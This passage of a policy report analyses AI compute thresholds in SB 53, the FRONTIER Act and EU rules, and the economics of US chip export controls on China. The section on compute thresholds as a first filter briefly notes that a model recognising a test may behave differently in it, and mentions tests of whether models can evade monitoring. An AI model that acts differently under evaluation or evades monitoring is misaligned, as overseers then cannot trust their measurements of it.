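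### Indexing and revenue tests

SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation each year. At 3% inflation, a $100 million threshold would rise to $103 million after a year, but the price of renting an H100 rose 38% in five months. Indexing the threshold to the price of compute would work better, but it would recreate a threshold in operations, and people would also argue about which price index to use.

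If the aim is to keep covering models of the same ability, the threshold also has to fall as algorithms improve:

new threshold = old threshold × p / a

As in the formula for waiting times, p is the factor by which the price of an operation changes in a year, and a is the yearly gain from algorithms. If algorithms give a threefold gain, a $100 million threshold should fall to $22 million after a year if the price falls by a third, and to $43 million if the price rises by 30%. Indexing the threshold to inflation would raise it in both cases.

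Revenue tests avoid the problem because they measure a company's sales. They spare universities and small firms, and outsiders can often check whether a company meets them. California's legislature first considered a revenue threshold of $100 million for SB 53 and raised it to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. But a company with billions from investors and hardly any sales would owe only the basic duties under SB 53. The same is true under the FRONTIER Act, whose higher tiers require both revenue and spending. Anthropic's proposal closes this gap by covering developers that meet either the revenue test or the spending test.

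Price changes can push a developer over a threshold set in dollars. Suppose a developer with enough revenue spends $700 million on compute and $200 million on other AI development over 36 months, which is below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold. If its compute costs 20% more, the same work costs $1.04 billion and the developer enters the "large" tier. Measuring spending over three years limits the effect of a brief jump in rental prices.

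### Frontier models below the line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in an essay published on 4 December 2026 that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that many took far fewer, and that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said these include models that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, backslashN notes, so the models are not below 10^26 merely because Anthropic left those phases out.

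This makes 10^26 operations a poor proxy for a model's ability. According to Lawfare, the threshold rests on scaling laws, the finding that models generally improve with more training compute. That relationship holds when developers use similar methods, but it is much less useful for comparing models made a year apart or by companies with different methods. McCandlish, for example, believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals.

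In early 2025, Anthropic said in a statement that Willison (2025) published that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It would therefore have met neither of SB 1047's tests. At the rental prices of the time, $30 million bought about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the model probably crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Kaplan and McCandlish spoke only of released models, and did not say which ones fall below 10^26 operations or by how much. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts also show three unreleased models, the latest from November and considerably more capable than Anthropic's best public model. Replying to backslashN, Nesov guesses that the strongest public models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations and that several Opus models took fewer. He puts Fable 5.0 at perhaps 3 × 10^26.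 If methods introduced since then are about three times as efficient, as he also guesses, a developer could now build an equally good model with about 10^26 operations, right at the threshold.

A company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer, but many of the duties concern only its frontier models, so it can release a strong model below the threshold without the required report. McCandlish says that reliance on the threshold left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. The FRONTIER Act would have the same gap in an emergency, because its power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk applies only to models above 10^26 operations. The bill would also stop states from adding new duties in the same areas, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

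### Staying below on purpose

Expensive compute gives developers another reason to stay under a threshold. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and trims it to just under 10^26. That saves 14 million H100-hours, worth $24 million at $1.70 an hour or $40 million at $2.88. Under the capability formula of Ho and colleagues, the model would score 0.03 points lower, a loss equal to about three weeks of progress at the frontier. The reports and plans that SB 53 requires probably cost much less than $40 million, so saving on compute is a stronger motive for trimming the run than avoiding those requirements.

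A developer can also shift computing to uses that the law does not clearly count. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not mention the operations that a larger model uses to produce training examples for a smaller one, or those that a finished model uses to generate longer reasoning for each answer.

There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the size of its models to avoid regulation. It has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

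### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds treat them as a first screen rather than a measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group prepared for the governor, describes compute alone as not the best test but one that could serve as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny" (quoted in *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*). Regulators would then look at a model's risks and how people use it.

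When California reviews SB 53's definitions, it has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A count of operations does well on the first two. A capability test can't be run until the model exists, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. But outsiders have trouble verifying operation counts because companies keep them secret. Nesov, who studies these counts closely, had guessed about 3 × 10^26 operations for Opus models and now puts them below 10^26.

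A filter that catches too many models does little harm because later tests can clear the harmless ones, but it fails if it misses dangerous ones. That favors a threshold below 10^26 operations, combined with a revenue or spending test to spare small developers and capability tests to decide how much scrutiny each model gets. The EU comes closest to this, since the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model is not one. Kaplan wants governments to combine capability benchmarks with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, auditors inside the companies, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. A California state review in November recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous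 OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). That would cover some of the compute that a threshold for single training runs misses.

Any of these thresholds will need updating, and the laws differ in who can do it. SB 53's drafters removed a power that would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department will send recommendations to the legislature, the first by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds every two years, weighing efficiency, training costs and inflation, but could only raise them, which would exempt more developers. That limit addresses a worry among some critics of the bill, described in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, that a regulator could move the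 thresholds to target open-weight models.

Algorithms are improving three- to sixfold a year, so a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 between 1.3 and 2.1 years from now. Even Anthropic's lower threshold would therefore probably need another cut in 2028. The European Commission can lower its threshold by regulation unless the European Parliament or member governments object, while California would have to pass a new law. The official in charge of the FRONTIER Act could not lower that act's threshold.

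## What does scarcity change in chip export controls?

Scarcity reduces the revenue American chipmakers lose to export controls, because they can sell the chips they withhold from China to other customers. It can also make smuggling more profitable, and it gives the US government more influence over countries that need American chips. A sale to China deprives an American buyer if the chip comes from a factory that is already full, but not if it comes from unsold stock.

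### The rules in December 2026

The United States has tightened and loosened its controls several times since 2022. The table draws mainly on Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* and a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
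| October 2023 | Wider controls, which also cover chips designed to fall just below the earlier limits |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM sold separately from AI chips |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Controls on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies; formal repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

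Nvidia is still barred from selling Blackwell or Rubin chips to China, but a January rule made H200 sales there possible. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16), and a B200 has about 36,000.

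The exporter has to certify that a sale will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from chips for US users. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of that product's shipments to US customers. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the government collects a 25% fee.

By May 2026 the US government had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies wanted to send to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That many H200s would have increased China's computing power by about three quarters from its level at the end of 2025. But Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that very few had shipped by July.

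Beijing was part of the reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without explaining why. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, enough to pay for only about 89,000 H200s at a reported price of $27,000 each. Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or else the 600,000 figure is too high.

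The November rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will give companies based in China or certain other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, those chips would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations. Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

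The rule may be open to a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that.

### When an H200 displaces a better chip

CNAS argues that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) is more detailed and treats new production and existing stock separately.

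New H200s need the same scarce wafers, HBM and packaging as other AI chips. The H200 even uses the same type of HBM stack as the B200, with six stacks in an H200 and eight in a B200. The memory for 100,000 H200s would therefore be enough for 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is about 2.27 times as fast, the computing power lost for each unit exported is

(6 / 8) × 2.27 = 1.7

This assumes that memory is the scarcest input. An H200 has one large logic die and a B200 has two. If wafers were the scarcest input instead, 100,000 H200s would displace only 50,000 B200s, and the ratio would be 1.14.

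The H200 and Rubin are less interchangeable because they use different nodes and generations of HBM. TSMC's 4 nm and 3 nm lines share 85% to 90% of their tools, but TSMC and the memory makers plan production far ahead, so canceling an H200 order frees capacity for Rubin only after a delay.

In March 2026, Nvidia reportedly halted production of H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to its Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and others had already placed orders. It had made about 250,000 H200s for China since January but was still waiting for Beijing to allow them in. The move is good evidence that the two products compete for capacity, though it doesn't show how many extra Rubin chips were produced as a result. Later that month Nvidia said it was restarting H200 production for China, so it can evidently shift capacity in both directions.

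If memory supply limited chip production, making those 250,000 H200s meant making about 187,500 fewer B200s. Those B200s would have provided as much computing power as 425,000 H100s, or more than a third of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

The Institute for Progress found only weak evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock of H200s to China would displace American orders. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, enough to fill 80% of the licenses later approved. Because customers wanted Blackwell chips, sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

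That conclusion dates from March, and H200 rental prices have since risen sharply, reaching $6.53 an hour in late 2026. At that rate, a chip bought for $27,000 and used 80% of the time would earn back its price in about seven months, not counting server and electricity costs. American buyers would probably have wanted the stock by late 2026.

### Is supply really fixed?

The Institute for Progress assumes that HBM supply cannot grow at all and describes the resulting losses as maximums. The supply and demand model used earlier allows a less extreme assumption. A small extra order from China raises the price, which brings out some extra supply and drives away some other buyers. The share of the order that comes at other buyers' expense is

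displaced share = d / (s + d)

where s and d are again the elasticities of supply and demand. With d at 0.5, other buyers lose 83 chips for every 100 exported if s is 0.1, 50 if it is 0.5, and 20 if it is 2. The zero-sum argument is therefore nearly right over a few months but much weaker over several years. About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If American buyers bore the same proportion of the loss, they would lose about 62 of the 83 chips.

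Nvidia's statements support the short-run version. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion of data-center revenue next year. Nvidia's Colette Kress said the rule would not reduce total revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of orders for advanced chips. She had a reason to reassure investors, but if she was right, other customers were waiting for the same supply.

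### What an exporter can certify

Nvidia knows its own orders and delivery times, but not what TSMC would do with capacity that Nvidia gave up. That capacity might go to Google's TPUs or to Apple's phones. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly promise that its exports displace no American supply. The Institute for Progress thinks BIS could check such a promise by asking TSMC and the memory makers, and by comparing the price offered to China with what American customers would pay.

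The January rule doesn't say how to measure displacement. Read literally, it is very strict. The exporter must not delay an American order for any of its advanced chips, and Nvidia reportedly had a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells. BIS nevertheless approved exports close to the cap, which the Institute for Progress estimates at 817,000 to one million chips. The large stock of H200s may explain some of the approvals.

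### The case for selling to China

Scarcity weakens the economic argument against export controls, which is that Chinese sales help pay for American research into the next generation of chips. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can use the same capacity to supply other buyers. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* reports an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China's AI chip market could be worth $50 billion by 2026. But CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that licensed Chinese sales made up about 2% of the company's revenue in a quarter when it earned $65.3 billion in profit. Chinese orders would matter much more in a glut, when they could keep production lines busy.

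Supporters also want Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology. Engineers who have written software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and every customer Nvidia keeps is one fewer for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. CNAS (2025) replies that a chip is a one-time purchase, unlike electricity, which the supplier can cut off or reprice. Developers can also move to other hardware, as Anthropic did when it began using chips other than Nvidia's. But Chinese companies have weaker alternatives, so switching would be harder for them.

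A related argument is that controls speed up China's own chip industry. US officials feared that selling China no chips would help Huawei, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* notes that Chinese companies had worked harder on their own chips since the 2022 controls. Selling them the H200 while withholding better chips was supposed to slow that effort and preserve the American lead.

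Beijing's response makes the argument that selling H200s keeps Chinese companies dependent on American chips less convincing. Chinese regulators considered tying H200 imports to purchases of domestic chips, then held up most deliveries, and companies can't depend on chips that their own government won't let in. Huawei is also short of manufacturing capacity, so for now it can probably sell everything it makes whether or not H200s are available. The argument is stronger over several years, because a protected market gives Huawei and its suppliers more reason to invest.

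Some analysts care more about the number of chips than about whether to sell any. For the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the important question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* criticizes the January rule for not protecting America's overall lead in computing power, and estimates that it could allow as many as two million sales, twice the Institute for Progress's upper estimate. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* suggests another option, renting foreign customers chips in American data centers. The United States could end that access later, but until then the chips would be unavailable to other users.

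### How short of chips is China?

A US official said in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Huawei aims to make 600,000 of its top 910C chips in 2026. An H200 has about 32% more processing power than a 910C, so 600,000 910Cs would equal about 455,000 H200s, or half the number of chips that the United States approved for export. Figures from the Institute for Progress imply that all Chinese manufacturers together can make the equivalent of only about 250,000 H200s in 2026.

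Imported and rented chips therefore matter a great deal to China. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling 22%, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The institute expects China to have the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, according to a German investor report, *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). Before the November rule, China was on course to add 1.3 million more in 2027, about half of them through remote access. If the rule stops half of that remote capacity, China will add about 975,000 and end 2027 with 11% less computing power than it would have had without the rule.

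These estimates are uncertain, especially for smuggling. A 22% share of 1.7 million is about 374,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 at the end of 2025.

Chip rents in China rose in early 2026, though not faster than elsewhere. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) relays Chinese reports that H100 rents had risen 20% to 30% since October 2025, while SemiAnalysis's figure for one-year rentals rose 38% by March. More than a year after it was bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, one H200 system was worth 3 million yuan. Alibaba raised prices for some AI computing by 5% to 34%, but JD Cloud did not change its main prices.

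### What a smuggled chip is worth

The incentive to smuggle chips into China comes from the difference between the price there and the price elsewhere. A worldwide shortage alone does not make smuggling more profitable, because a reseller could also get a high price from a legal buyer. The price difference seems to have grown in November 2026, when rental prices for Nvidia's B300 reportedly rose in China while they fell in the United States.

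Freedom Bunker reported that B300 servers had reached $3 million on China's grey market. A server usually holds eight B300s, which cost about $544,000 at the median asking price, so a seller would gain almost $2.5 million per server. If the authorities seized one shipment in ten, the fine would have to exceed about $22 million per seized server to remove the expected profit. If they seized half, a fine of about $2 million would be enough. More inspections can therefore deter smuggling with much smaller fines.

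In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. Another indictment alleges that a company sent China at least $510 million of servers. In November the government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips.

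Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled there, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules.

BIS had only eight export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress approves the money.

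### Location checks, HBM and priority for American buyers

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location and would require companies to report suspected diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In late November, Reuters reported that Congress might include it in the annual defense bill expected in December. The bill has bipartisan support, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), but it is not yet law.

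Nvidia has opposed a legal requirement but offers its own location software. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use the software, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). The software already monitors more than 100,000 processors, a tiny share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Location checks can detect that a chip has left the country where it belongs but not who is renting it, so enforcing the remote-access rule also requires checks on customers.

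CNAS proposes letting only approved chip designers buy HBM. The list of approved buyers would be short, because only a few companies need HBM that is not already part of a finished chip. This restriction could limit China's output of AI chips even if Chinese factories made more logic chips. The government has not adopted the idea, and the November data-center control does not cover HBM sold separately.

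Two bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the earlier GAIN AI Act, are part of an effort in Congress to give American buyers priority. Neither has become law, but the January rule already includes a form of this priority. If BIS enforces it strictly, the rule would probably work much like a ban during a severe shortage, when some American customer would almost always want the chip, though it would block very few sales in a glut.

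### Allies and other buyers

The January rule protects only chips for use in the United States. Exports to China could therefore delay an order for a data center in Britain or Japan without breaking the exporter's promise. CNAS wants the United States to favor its allies too, partly because American companies run many data centers abroad. If those companies could not send chips there, they might not have enough buildings and power for them at home.

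The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. It also covers the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Israeli chip designers without existing US approval face new obstacles in having advanced chips made.

Southeast Asian data centers now have to replace many of their Chinese customers, and they may cut prices to attract American ones. The region hosts about three quarters of China's remote capacity, or roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents on the Institute for Progress's figures, which is about as much as SpaceX's Colossus 1. This capacity would add only about 5% to the compute that the five leading American developers had at the end of 2025, but losing it would reduce China's total compute by around 18%.

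As long as other suppliers can't meet demand, governments that want chips have little choice but to negotiate with Washington. When the United States considered letting the United Arab Emirates import at least 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, the talks covered where the data centers would be, who would run them and what obligations would come with access. CEPA compares such decisions to agreements on military bases or nuclear cooperation. The Commerce Department has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the controls. These threats will matter less once chips are plentiful, especially if Huawei has enough to export.
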